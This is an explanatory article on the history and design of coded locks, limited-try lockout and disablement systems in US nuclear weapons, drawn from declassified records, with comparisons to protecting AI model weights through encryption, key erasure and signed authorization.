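# Limited-try lockout and command disablement in nuclear weapons, and their use for controlling AI

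## Why nuclear weapons carry coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded device in or attached to a nuclear weapon. It blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe. Later models accept several different codes, and some stop accepting codes after a set number of wrong entries, which engineers call limited-try lockout. Some weapons also have a mechanism that lets a person disable them on command, and some damage their own critical parts when they detect tampering. The owner of an AI model worth stealing has a similar problem, because they want it to run only for the right people.

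### Complete weapons on allied airfields

For most of the first decade of the nuclear age, a US bomb in storage was incomplete. Its fissile material was kept in a separate capsule in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and crews were to insert the capsule only in preparation for war. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), William Stevens calls this control absolute against everything except deliberate human action. Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. In 1957, "sealed-pit" weapons began to replace the capsule design. Their fissile material sits permanently inside a shell of explosive, so whoever has the weapon also has its fissile material.

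In early 1960, the US began deploying nuclear weapons more widely in Europe, at allied bases as well as its own. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. As retold in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), Agnew found German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons and effectively under the control of their German pilots. In this account, he ended up advising the young US soldier on guard to shoot the bombs if the pilots tried to leave without orders.

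The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that about 500 warheads had gone to Europe up to 1961, when the new Kennedy administration held back further shipments while it studied custody and control. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the committee that roughly 1,580 would be in position for non-US forces by July 1962, and that this shipment would go ahead before the locks were installed.

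### From a safety switch to Kennedy's order

Sandia already had the main component, which it had developed to keep demolition charges from arming by accident. Missile warheads had devices that prevented arming on the ground by sensing the conditions of flight, but a demolition charge never flies. According to Stevens, a Sandia engineer named Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The series was a code, though Stevens adds that it was not a cryptographic one. Agnew had heard a briefing on the switch in 1960, and after the European tour he connected it with the committee's worry about custody.

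The laboratories named the device the "prescribed action link", and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used that name in a letter about its hearings. The military services insisted on "permissive action link". Some official studies in 1961 held that guards and procedures were enough without such hardware. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum sent to Kennedy during the Berlin crisis, reported one task force's finding that existing safeguards were adequate against accidental detonation and against the seizure of at least some of the weapons.

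Kennedy settled the question on June 6, 1962. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) he committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands or on their way there, for US and allied forces alike. An attached study by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, set out what a lock might be for, in rising order of difficulty:

1. to stop a single mentally disturbed person;
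2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. to keep US or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make sure that an organized group or a foreign power that seized a weapon could not use it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part. The fourth was not yet possible because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He recommended research on such a weapon, and Kennedy's order called for urgent work on more advanced links.

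Under the 1962 plan, bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so technicians would temporarily fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed in order to arm. The plugs for those bombs, for short-range missiles and for the 8-inch artillery shell would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner priced five versions of the program. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which also covered all US weapons committed to NATO in Europe. It would cost $23.4 million and was expected to be complete in August 1964.

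### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, states that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Use control is the part of this effort that covers the design features and procedures that allow authorized use and prevent deliberate unauthorized use. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of an official manual, uses the slightly weaker wording "prevent or delay", and for the PAL itself it mentions only delay. By that definition, a lock succeeds if it gives guards enough time to retake a weapon, even if a patient thief could eventually defeat it.

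The two halves of the rule conflict. Wiesner reported general agreement that the new locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. But a locked weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive from headquarters. Wiesner thought this problem of communication and management could be very simple or very complex, depending on who held the numbers. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) warned planners to take care that central control did not give an enemy, or an enemy's agents, a way to disable a significant part of the US arsenal. This is the danger of denial, in which rightful users lose a capability through error, malfunction or hostile action. Every lock carries this danger, which grows with the number of weapons that depend on the same code or channel.

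### Accidents and adversaries

US nuclear weapons contain both safety mechanisms, which guard against accidents, and security mechanisms, which have to resist someone who is trying to defeat them. The two kinds of mechanism can look alike.

The handbook describes a safety device, the stronglink, as a kind of electrical combination lock. It opens only on a unique pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern makes it lock up in a safe state. Designers chose the patterns so that lightning or static electricity would have far less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing them. The pattern need not be secret to prevent such accidents, whereas a PAL code gives no protection once the wrong person knows it.

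The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. No such figure exists for misuse. Stevens defines use control as the probability that an adversary could produce a detonation once physical security had failed, but writes that nobody can meaningfully calculate it. Analysts work through threat scenarios instead. The reason is that measures that work against mistakes may fail against a person who wants the weapon to go off, as the Sandia report of 1961 explained in its account of a psychotic, a saboteur or a crew acting on bad information.

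Sandia therefore kept the two kinds of mechanism in separate hardware and gave them to separate design groups. Both are essentially open switches in the arming circuit, but they should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after an irrevocable commitment to the target. A use-control switch should close soon after a valid order, so that the weapon is ready. In a case Stevens describes, the B61-5 bomb had a stronglink, but the aging F-4 aircraft could not send it the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should enter the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the stronglink altogether, which left bombs on peacetime alert without one of their two detonation-safety features. The 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable" in the sense that reviewers must check every use-control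 design for its effect on safety, which is compatible with separate hardware.

### The order and the code

A second distinction is between authorizing the use of a weapon and enabling the weapon, which are easy to confuse because the authorization and the code can both arrive as a string of characters. The authorization tells the people with the weapon that the president has ordered its use, while the code changes the state of a switch. Troops need the order to be permitted to use the weapon and the code to be able to use it.

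Wiesner's study treats the order to use a weapon and the code that unlocks it separately. Headquarters could send the unlocking code wherever it could send a "go code", or give it to the US custodian in the field ahead of time. The custodian would then be as ready to act as before the locks existed, but would still need permission. Under the 1996 Department of Defense manual, releasing a weapon to a NATO ally requires a valid control order sent through two channels, one to the allied unit and one to the American unit that guards the weapon. On US strategic missiles and bombers, the order and the unlocking code are more closely linked, because crews need an outside code that arrives in the same kind of message as the president's order.

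### Four responses to an attack

When a locked device detects repeated wrong codes or an attempt to open it, it can respond in several ways. The four below differ mainly in how hard they are to undo.

| Response | What happens | What recovery takes | Nearest nuclear feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout until reset | The device refuses further codes | A reset by an authorized person | Limited-try lockout, where a reset is possible |
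| Key erasure | The device deletes a secret key, and the data it protects become unreadable there | Another copy of the key | None in the Department of Defense's list |
| Disablement without explosives | Essential parts stop working | Repair or new parts | Command disablement |
| Physical destruction | Parts break beyond use | A new device | Active protection, at its most severe |

Erasing a key is less severe than destroying the machine only if a spare key exists. Erasing the only copy can be a greater loss, because nobody can buy a replacement key.

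In the handbook, command disablement is non-violent and needs a human to start it, while active protection senses an attempt to reach critical components, then damages or destroys them with no human decision. Active protection therefore works even if every guard is dead, but guards can't stop it if a faulty sensor reading sets it off. Neither system is on every US weapon.

### Weights, keys and signatures

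Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a large model means adjusting billions or even trillions of them until the model performs well, which can take months and enormous amounts of computing. The weights are then stored in files. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a hand. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. The comparison with a bomb is weakest here, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the owner's files. Nothing the owner then does to those files will affect the copy.

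Cryptographic gating makes a model or an action unavailable until someone presents a valid key or digital signature. Encrypted weights look like noise until someone decrypts them with the right key, which is a secret number. The holder of a private key can sign a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed. To enable a model only on approved machines, an owner stores the weights encrypted and releases the key only to those machines. To require authorization for an action, the owner leaves the model running but sets up an outside system, such as a payment server, to refuse the model's instruction unless an approved person has signed it.

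Whether each of the four responses suits AI depends on what it would act on and whom it would harm. A lockout might interrupt a hospital or a company that relies on the model. Erasing the key in a stolen server could leave the thief with unreadable data while the owner still has a working backup, provided that the thief has not already copied the decrypted weights and that the owner kept the key elsewhere. Destroying a chip protects little if the same files are on many others. An enemy might also trigger any of these responses on purpose, or a careless employee by mistake. Sandia had the same worry about nuclear weapons in 1961.

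### What the public can know

The inner workings of PALs and of the disablement systems remain classified. The official handbooks state only that a feature exists and what it achieves. Declassified White House papers give aims, costs and schedules. Laboratory histories give more detail, but with gaps. Stevens wrote a classified history and a pared-down version for wider circulation. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that obtained the pared-down version under the Freedom of Information Act with passages missing, reports that the Department of Energy raised even that version's classification to secret. Participants such as Agnew describe some events, often decades afterward, and Burr notes that the makers of the Sandia film in which Agnew appears avoided anything they believed to be secret.

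Outside researchers have tried to reconstruct the rest from budget papers, testimony and general engineering knowledge. Their accounts of code lengths and features are often detailed but sometimes conflict. Claims about how a lock works inside are therefore less reliable than official statements that the lock exists.

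## What declassified records show about codes and lockout

The fullest official account of PAL codes is a 1990 handbook for readers with secret clearances, written by Sandia and the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon office that managed the stockpile. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US warheads, released it with many passages deleted. A much shorter declassified paper, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), lists the coded switches then in service and the weapons that carried them. The 1975 date, taken from an online catalogue, must be too early, because the paper credits the switches to the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.

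Most of the remaining detail comes from outside researchers. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) includes a table that describes each lock type in one line. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) matches the types to the weapons then in the stockpile. Elliott drew on Nuclear Weapon Archive, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

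### From a dial to a 12-digit code

Each PAL category letter stands for one generation of the device. In the table below, "B" before a number means a bomb, "W" means a warhead for a missile or an artillery shell, and the number after a hyphen is the version.

| Generation | Code | How people entered it | Weapons that carried it | What was new | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 5 | By hand, on the weapon | Demolition charges, artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | A combination lock on the weapon | Official |
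| Category A | One 4-digit code | Handheld device | Pershing 1A missile | An electromechanical switch | Official, except for the handheld device |
| Category B | One 4-digit code | Cockpit controller or ground equipment | B43, B57-2 and B61-0 bombs, Walleye glide bomb | Unlocking from the cockpit; limited tries in a later version | Official, except for limited tries and ground entry |
| Category C | One 6-digit code | Not public | Not public | A longer code | Outside researchers |
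| Category D | Up to six 6-digit codes | Ground equipment or cockpit controller | Lance missile, B61-2, B61-5 and B61-7 bombs, W79 artillery shell | Several codes in one switch | Official |
| Category F | Several 12-digit codes | Cockpit controller, on bombs | B61-3, B61-4 and B61-10 bombs | Longer codes | Outside researchers; an official timeline confirms only that the category exists |

By 1990 Sandia had put eight distinct PAL devices into service, and the handbook's timeline has eight entries: A, B, B′, C, D, F, G and D′. Public tables usually stop at F. The timeline refers to another table for the meaning of the letters, but the released version lacks that table.

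The mechanical locks came first. In August 1959 the Department of Defense asked Sandia for a remotely operated lock to replace the 3-digit combination locks on demolition charges, and by November 1960 Sandia had 4-digit prototypes. Meanwhile the Army developed its own combination locks for artillery shells. The State Department paper describes the mechanical locks as five-digit devices for preventing unauthorized use "in the intended mode". That purpose was narrow. The lock on the 8-inch shell, for example, sat on the rear of the projectile and kept people from loading it into a howitzer.

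Category A replaced the dial with an electromechanical switch. Category B served a similar purpose for bombs but worked with a cockpit controller, so a bomb could stay locked on the runway and during much of the flight. Not every aircraft had this connection. Elliott reports that on the B-1 bomber, someone had to unlock the PAL before takeoff, and a separate coded switch then kept the crew from releasing the bomb.

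Little is documented about Category C. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as a switch with a single 6-digit code, but the State Department paper does not list it among the devices in use, and neither source names a weapon that had it.

Category D is much better documented. Sandia designed it for the warhead of the short-range Lance missile, and it also worked with cockpit controls. Elliott dates these more capable locks to the 1980s, which is probably too late. The Lance warhead was in the stockpile by 1973, and the B61-5, which the State Department paper also lists under Category D, entered in 1977.

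The 12-digit code often attributed to Category F is uncertain. The 1990 handbook already lists the category, yet it describes "current" PALs as holding 6-digit codes. That description may cover only the most common type, or outsiders may have the length wrong; the released text does not show which.

New PAL categories slowly replaced old ones. In 1990 the remaining Pershing 1A warheads still had Category A locks, artillery shells still had combination locks, and a third of US nuclear weapons overseas had no PAL. Some weapons were hard to upgrade. When engineers improved the safety of the B53 bomb in the late 1980s, they did not try to add use control because the schedule was short and few wires passed through the bomb's sealed case.

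Not every strategic weapon needed a lock inside the warhead. The handbook states that the Minuteman missile's W62 warhead, whose PAL type Elliott had marked as unknown, had no PAL. The Air Force controlled it through launch procedures instead.

### Several codes in one weapon

The Department of Defense confirms in its handbook that most modern US PAL systems contain a multiple-code switch, but does not explain how the switch is used. The State Department paper describes Category D as having a "selective unlock capability" with six 6-digit codes, any one of which allows arming. The 1990 handbook likewise lists a maximum of six release codes.

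As an invented example of what selective unlocking could mean, suppose a headquarters controls ten bombs at a northern base and ten at a southern one. Technicians store the codes 271604 and 880135 in every northern bomb, and 643092 and 880135 in every southern bomb.

| Code that headquarters sends | Northern bombs | Southern bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 271604 | Unlock | Stay locked |
| 643092 | Stay locked | Unlock |
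| 880135 | Unlock | Unlock |

If headquarters broadcasts 271604, crews at both bases may receive it. If both crews enter the code, only the northern bombs unlock, because only their switches store that number. Headquarters can therefore release half the bombs over a channel that everyone hears.

Technicians could also separate the two bases with single-code locks by setting a different code at each. But each bomb would then belong to only one group, so releasing all twenty would take two codes, and releasing the bombs at fifty bases would take fifty. If every bomb also stores the same second code, that code alone can release them all. With six places for codes, one bomb can belong to six overlapping groups, such as all the bombs at a base, all those of one type or all those in Europe.

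However, a widely shared code does more damage if it leaks. In the example, someone who learned 271604 could unlock ten bombs, while someone who learned 880135 could unlock all twenty. Losing a code also does more harm when more weapons depend on it, although in this case the separate base codes would serve as a backup.

This flexibility suited the change in US policy to flexible response, a doctrine under which a president might use a few nuclear weapons and hold back the rest to try to keep a war from growing. Sandia's engineers complained in 1990 that the military could not fully support this doctrine while so many older, single-code weapons remained in service.

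Elliott reports that Category D and F locks also accept training codes, which make a weapon respond as if it were armed, without arming it. A crew could use them to practice the whole procedure on a real weapon without learning a real unlock code. Other open histories mention codes that relock or disable a weapon.

The official evidence for these extra codes is weaker than for the six unlock codes. Sandia has confirmed that its equipment can lock weapons as well as unlock them, but the released documents do not describe a training code. It is unclear whether such a code would take up one of the six places. The 1990 handbook mentions a separate 3-digit code for disablement, which suggests that at least some weapons did not use an ordinary 6-digit PAL code for that purpose.

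### The spread of limited tries

Category A, the earliest type of coded switch, allowed unlimited attempts at the code, according to Elliott, who infers that its designers expected the weapon to remain in fairly secure custody. A rogue officer at a guarded base would have little chance to try all 10,000 possible codes, but a thief who had taken the weapon elsewhere could keep trying until one worked.

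Limited-try lockout was meant to stop a thief from guessing the code by repeated tries. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, it first appeared in a later version of Category B and was also a feature of Categories C, D and F. That later version may be the B′ in the official timeline, but no released document connects the two. The State Department paper describes B and B′ together and covers only their code length and cockpit control.

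A handbook released by the National Nuclear Security Administration officially confirms the lockout feature. A 1990 PAL counted consecutive failed attempts and permanently locked the weapon when they reached a specified number. According to the handbook, the purpose was to keep an adversary from guessing a release code.

The word "consecutive" suggests that a correct code resets the count. If so, a crew that mistypes a digit once a year would not accumulate failures toward lockout, provided it enters the correct code in between. The number of failures a PAL allows is not public. The released documents do not show whether that number varies between weapons or whether the count decreases over time.

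Using multiple codes complicates the counting of tries. In the invented example, a southern crew that entered the northern code would presumably use up a try, even though the code was genuine and came from headquarters. A commander who sends codes to selected groups therefore has to make clear which crews should enter them. This is an inference from the public description, because no released document explains how a PAL treats a valid code meant for another group.

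Lockout protects only against guessing the code, not against bypassing the switch. According to the handbook, the defense against bypass is the weapon's unfamiliar and complicated interior. The circuits that the PAL controls lie deep inside the weapon, and a thief would have to find them without the special tools for taking it apart.

Stronglinks, the safety switches that guard against accidents, also lock after a wrong input. One stronglink in the B61-5 needed a sequence of 47 pulses, and the handbook calls its locked position "SAFE/RESET". Evidence that technicians could reset this switch does not show that they could reset a PAL.

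### Reset or rebuild

Open sources appear to disagree about how to recover a weapon after too many wrong codes. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a "lockout until reset", which implies that someone can restore the lock to service. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that too many wrong codes leave a weapon permanently inoperative, and that it must then go back to the weapons plant for reassembly.

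The accounts conflict much less when the categories are considered separately. Nuclear Weapon Archive mentions a reset only for the later Category B. For C, D and F, it lists only "lockout" and does not describe recovery. Stein and Feaver were writing about D and F. Both accounts could be right if designers first used a lock that technicians could reset and later switched to one that they could not reset.

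The 1990 handbook supports Stein and Feaver on the main point, since it uses the word "permanently" for the PALs of its day. It deserves more weight than either outside account because the laboratory that designed the locks helped write it, for readers who worked with the weapons. But it confirms less than Stein and Feaver claimed. It does not mention a return to the plant after lockout or describe any damage to the weapon's parts. It uses the phrase "major rebuild" only for command disablement, a separate system.

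A permanent lock may require factory work even if wrong codes break nothing. If no code will open the switch and the switch lies deep inside the weapon, technicians would have to take the weapon apart at the plant to replace the switch, and the weapon would be out of service until they did. This is the simplest explanation that fits the sources, but no released document confirms it.

It would matter a great deal to a commander whether a locked-out bomb needed a reset or a rebuild. A technician with the right equipment might reset a bomb in Europe at its own base. A rebuild would mean shipping it to the Pantex plant in Amarillo, Texas, where the Department of Energy assembles nuclear weapons, and the bomb would not be back in time for a short war.

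### Changing codes in the field

A code that never changes becomes less secret as more people handle it. The military therefore recodes its weapons by replacing the numbers stored in the locks. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that this usually happens on a regular schedule. Recoding also allows commanders to regroup weapons, because a bomb that moves from one base to another needs the new base's code.

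Until the 1990s, recoding was disruptive because crews had to take aircraft weapons off alert and recode them directly. Sandia trained military personnel for the job and supplied the equipment, which became more automated in the 1980s. By 1990 the services owned more than 20,000 pieces of use-control equipment in nearly seventy designs, many past their intended service life. New equipment had to work with every lock still in use. According to the handbook, this raised costs and sometimes limited how much security could be improved.

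Their solution was a multiple-code PAL that allowed encryption of all peacetime code operations. The released text does not describe the cryptography, but in a familiar general method, equipment at headquarters would encrypt a new code with a key that the weapon also holds. People in the field would carry only the encrypted code, and the weapon would decrypt it internally and store the result. Someone who stole the encrypted code would not learn the code itself.

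Sandia expected that the new lock would let members of an ordinary operational unit do the recoding, and let them recode all the weapons on an aircraft from a single point while it stayed on alert. The first weapon due to receive the lock was the W82, a 155 mm artillery shell planned for the 1990s.

This kind of encryption protects a code while people store, move and change it. Its use is not evidence that the weapon needs the code to decrypt anything before it can detonate. Elliott lists encrypted detonator timing among the designs that outsiders have proposed, and treats it as speculation. The PAL in the declassified documents is a switch that interrupts a circuit, so it works differently from the encryption of model weights.

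### The Code Management System

The old equipment was not fully replaced until more than a decade after the handbook. Work on the Code Management System began in 1995, and its final approach was chosen in 1997, according to *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, an article in Sandia's newspaper, LabNews. The system entered use with US weapons in Europe on November 30, 2001. Sandia planned to replace the remaining equipment by the end of 2003 or early 2004, and the new system was fully in use by the spring of 2004.

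The system consists of equipment at headquarters and bases that works with the PALs inside the weapons. Staff use it to plan, store, change and track codes, to check a weapon's state, and to lock, unlock or recode it. The system also protects the secrecy and authenticity of command messages. The first delivery had nine software products and five hardware products, with about 160,000 lines of code, not counting comments.

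Its central part is a cryptographic processor that looks like a large metal laptop. Sandia delivered this to Europe early, in 1997, partly to avoid year-2000 date problems in computers. The field hardware fits in a kit the size of a small suitcase, and the first delivery supported fifty kits. Other products included a tester, a training simulator and an adapter for connecting the equipment.

Encrypted recoding required both new equipment and a weapon that could handle encrypted codes. The B61 bomb needed a modification called ALT 339 to handle them. With the new equipment and a modified bomb, technicians could recode the bomb without exposing the code at any point. Sandia LabNews also mentions "no-knowledge systems", apparently meaning that the people who operate the equipment do not learn the secrets it handles.

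Before end-to-end encryption, the secrecy of a new code depended partly on everyone who handled it on the way to the weapon. With encryption, those people could still lose, delay or destroy the message, but they could not read it, so secrecy depended more on headquarters and the cryptographic equipment. However, the military also came to depend on a common system, in which a single fault could affect many more weapons than a fault in one of the seventy older designs.

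### Use control in current weapons

Recent official documents contain rules about use control but few facts about individual locks. The main one is the Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which took effect that August. Its design requirement, like that of the 1996 manual, can be met by "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. The public text has a weaker provision for improvements, under which engineers "should" upgrade use control when they substantially refurbish a weapon. The specific requirements are in a classified attachment.

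The most prominent recent case is the B61-12 bomb, which the National Nuclear Security Administration finished producing in 2024, according to its budget testimony the following year. The program combined several older versions of the B61 into one and updated the non-nuclear components. The agency expects this to extend the bomb's service life by at least twenty years. The testimony credits the program with improving safety, reliability and accuracy, but does not list use control among the improvements. Elliott's table shows a mix of Category D and Category F locks on the older versions, so one lock design has presumably replaced two. The new lock's code length and the number of tries it allows are not public.

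The order also requires measures to keep anyone from subverting a weapon's components in ways that could prevent authorized use, and it extends this concern to digital systems. Sandia's 1961 warning was about enemies who might exploit central control of the codes, while the current rules address the possibility that someone tampers with parts or software before the weapon reaches the military.

The Department of Energy's order is more modest about stolen weapons than some earlier descriptions of the locks. In 1987, Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a Category D or F weapon without the code. Nearly forty years later, the department still directs its researchers to pursue technologies that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon. This is close to the hardest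 of the four aims Wiesner set out for Kennedy in 1962. The standing instruction suggests that the stockpile as a whole has not reached this goal, though the order does not describe how close any existing weapon comes.

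## What official records show about disabling a weapon

If a lock can only delay a thief, guards have to either retake the weapon in time or ruin it before they lose it. In the early 1960s, US troops had to rely on rifles, explosive charges and fuel to ruin a weapon. Engineers later developed dedicated equipment.

### Guards with rifles

Agnew's advice to shoot the bombs appears in two versions. In the Sandia film that Burr describes, Agnew recalls that the guard was unsure what he would do if the German pilots tried to take off. The other version opens *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on computer security. In that version, the guard is 18 and carries a carbine. He says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb.

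Anderson presents the second version as part of a report from Wiesner to Kennedy after the Cuban missile crisis, and describes Kennedy's order for locks as a response to that crisis. But Kennedy signed the order in June 1962, four months before the crisis. Agnew's own recollection is better evidence of what the guard said, although he gave it decades later.

Shooting a bomb would probably not have been a dependable way to disable it. The Department of Defense now classes bullet strikes, like crashes and fires, as an "abnormal environment", in which a weapon may stop working reliably but must not produce a nuclear explosion. If the weapon's explosive detonates at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The bombs Agnew saw predated these requirements. Even without a nuclear yield, a shot that set off the explosive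 could have scattered plutonium across the airfield.

Kennedy relied on similar improvisation during the missile crisis. The Jupiter was a US nuclear missile based in Turkey and Italy, with American custodians at the sites. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* describes a meeting on October 22, 1962, a few hours before Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. He had told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to get new orders to the Jupiter bases in Turkey. The crews were not to fire without Kennedy's personal authorization, even if the Soviet Union attacked them.

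Nitze answered that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered their standing orders sufficient and objected to sending new ones. He added that the chiefs' plan for responding to a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO called for immediate nuclear war. Kennedy insisted, and within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cabled the NATO commander that US custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable" the weapons if anyone tried to fire them.

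The quoted order did not specify a method. Coded switches for the Jupiter warhead were only just becoming available. According to Sandia's *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968), engineers released the design on September 25 and converted two warheads within four days. The history does not record when the other warheads were converted, so it is unclear whether any switches had reached Turkey by October 22. Without them, an American at the site would have had to notice the launch attempt and wreck the weapon in time, perhaps while armed allies tried to stop him.

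The same history records that in December 1963 officials authorized a "self-destruct unit" for some Mk 49 warheads withdrawn from the Thor missile. Sandia delivered the first unit in March 1964 and the last by June. The released text does not give the unit's purpose. It could have been meant to stop thieves or to destroy a warhead that had gone off course, so this is not evidence of a defense against theft.

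### Destroying a whole depot

The military also planned for the loss of an entire storage site. Stevens compares these plans to the old practice of spiking a cannon so that the enemy could not use it against its former owners. By 1961, the method was to attach explosive charges to the outside of every weapon in a group and detonate the charges just before the enemy arrived. Burning the weapons in liquid fuel was the last resort. The Pentagon's nuclear agency drafted a manual on the subject that year, and Sandia's safety specialists had to sign it before approval.

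One danger was that destroying a weapon might set off its neighbors. A 1960 Los Alamos study found that for certain bomb designs, an explosion in one could affect others nearby in a way that raised concern about a nuclear detonation. Engineers called this the "POPCORN" problem. In 1964 the Army began to worry about destroying a whole depot at once. Sandia offered to develop a firing network with delays between the explosions. The offer was not accepted, but Sandia continued the work through prototype testing. The question was still open in 1975, when, according to the National Security Archive, a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission warned that "there may be a problem."

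Stevens later toured storage sites in Europe and watched troops practice emergency destruction at every one. Their efficiency impressed him, but on reflection he was struck by the collateral damage that actually destroying the weapons en masse would cause.

Such plans made more sense during an invasion than during a dispute with an ally. Congressional staff told the State Department in 1960 that the leaders of an army coup in Turkey might seize poorly protected weapons. They had heard that General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, twice came close to evacuating all the weapons during that year's coup. Norstad denied it and said that staff had only routinely reviewed the evacuation plans.

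The worry returned in 1975, when Turkey began closing US bases after Congress cut off military aid. The National Security Archive describes a White House meeting in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reported that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into what were presumably storage areas. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger planned to avoid an incident by telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then taking the weapons out. Both episodes suggest that commanders would try to move weapons before they destroyed them. Blowing up a depot would have spread plutonium on the territory of a NATO member. A quieter way to disable weapons would be most useful in such a crisis if there was no time to fly them out.

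### Two official systems

The Department of Defense's handbook describes two systems, command disablement and active protection, neither of which is on every weapon. A person triggers command disablement, which is non-violent and can use equipment inside or outside the weapon. Active protection responds to tampering automatically.

In its 1996 manual, the Department of Defense distinguished less sharply between the two systems. It described both as ways to disable critical components and did not specify that command disablement was non-violent. The later wording may reflect different hardware or only a fuller description.

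The table compares these systems with two simpler measures. Some entries are inferences from the official definitions, because the public documents do not give operating procedures.

| Measure | What starts it | When it would help | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an essential part | The unit that holds the weapon | In storage, before any threat | Putting the part back |
| Command disablement | A person with the means to trigger it | When guards expect to lose the weapon | A major rebuild, in the 1990 handbook's account |
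| Active protection | A sensor in the weapon system | After a thief has the weapon and starts work on it | At least new components |
| Emergency destruction | Troops with explosives or fuel | When an enemy is about to overrun the site | Replacing the weapon |

Removing a part is the only measure in the table that is easy to undo. The 1996 manual describes keeping critical components in separate secure storage until an order to use the weapon arrives. According to Stevens, the Navy long wanted its local commanders to hold a removable part this way. It could not do so with submarine missiles because readying them would have taken too long.

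The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) describes a similar idea, self-destructing safes for arming plugs. After a false alarm in such a safe, the military would lose only a plug, rather than the whole bomb it would lose if the bomb itself self-destructed.

The current handbook describes command disablement as making a warhead "inoperable", while Stevens defines it as a way to make parts inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". The definitions are compatible because the delay depends on the thief. Damage that forces the owner to send a weapon back to the plant might permanently stop a terrorist group, but a government with its own weapons program might eventually repair it.

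The public documents do not state who may order command disablement. The separate 3-digit code in the 1990 handbook suggests that whoever triggers it needs to know that code. If only headquarters held the code, guards under attack might not receive it in time, but giving it to every guard would let one disloyal guard disable all the weapons at a base. A 3-digit code has only 1,000 possible values, which would be few for an unlocking code, but someone who guessed a disabling code could ruin a weapon but not set it off. The official definition does not mention a remote signal, although some foreign governments have feared a hidden American switch.

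Guards also have a reason to hesitate before disabling a weapon. Under the department's security standard, they must prevent unauthorized access and, if that fails, take any action necessary to regain control immediately. But the standard also aims to prevent damage to the weapons, and a guard who disables a bomb during a false alarm causes such damage.

Active protection removes that decision from the guard, but it has to distinguish theft from authorized maintenance. Anderson writes that authorized maintenance requires a separate code to switch off the tamper protection. The Department of Energy's weapons agency aims to have use-control features working from the earliest practical point in assembly until the latest practical point in dismantlement. Its own workers therefore handle weapons with such features in place, and a mistake in the procedure could disable a weapon.

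The weaklink, another automatic feature, responds to the physical conditions of an accident, though it can look like active protection. It is a part that a weapon needs in order to detonate, and designers make it fail in a fire or crash before the stronglink or the barrier around the critical parts gives way. It needs neither a sensor nor a decision, but a careful thief would avoid creating the conditions that make it fail.

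### Building a weapon that ruins itself

Stein and Feaver pointed out in 1987 that an attacker can defeat a lock by picking it or going around it. Sandia's first coded switch was vulnerable to both. Stevens reports that a facility of the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service, spent about two weeks trying to find the code of a prototype and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer, was not satisfied with that result and later worked out how to find the code.

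An intruder could also bypass the switch. Taylor visited the laboratories before he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs and described their work in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). He judged that Sandia's lock for the Jupiter was a feasible guard against deliberate misuse but did not protect against tampering or sabotage. It would provide only two to four hours of delay against an intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart.

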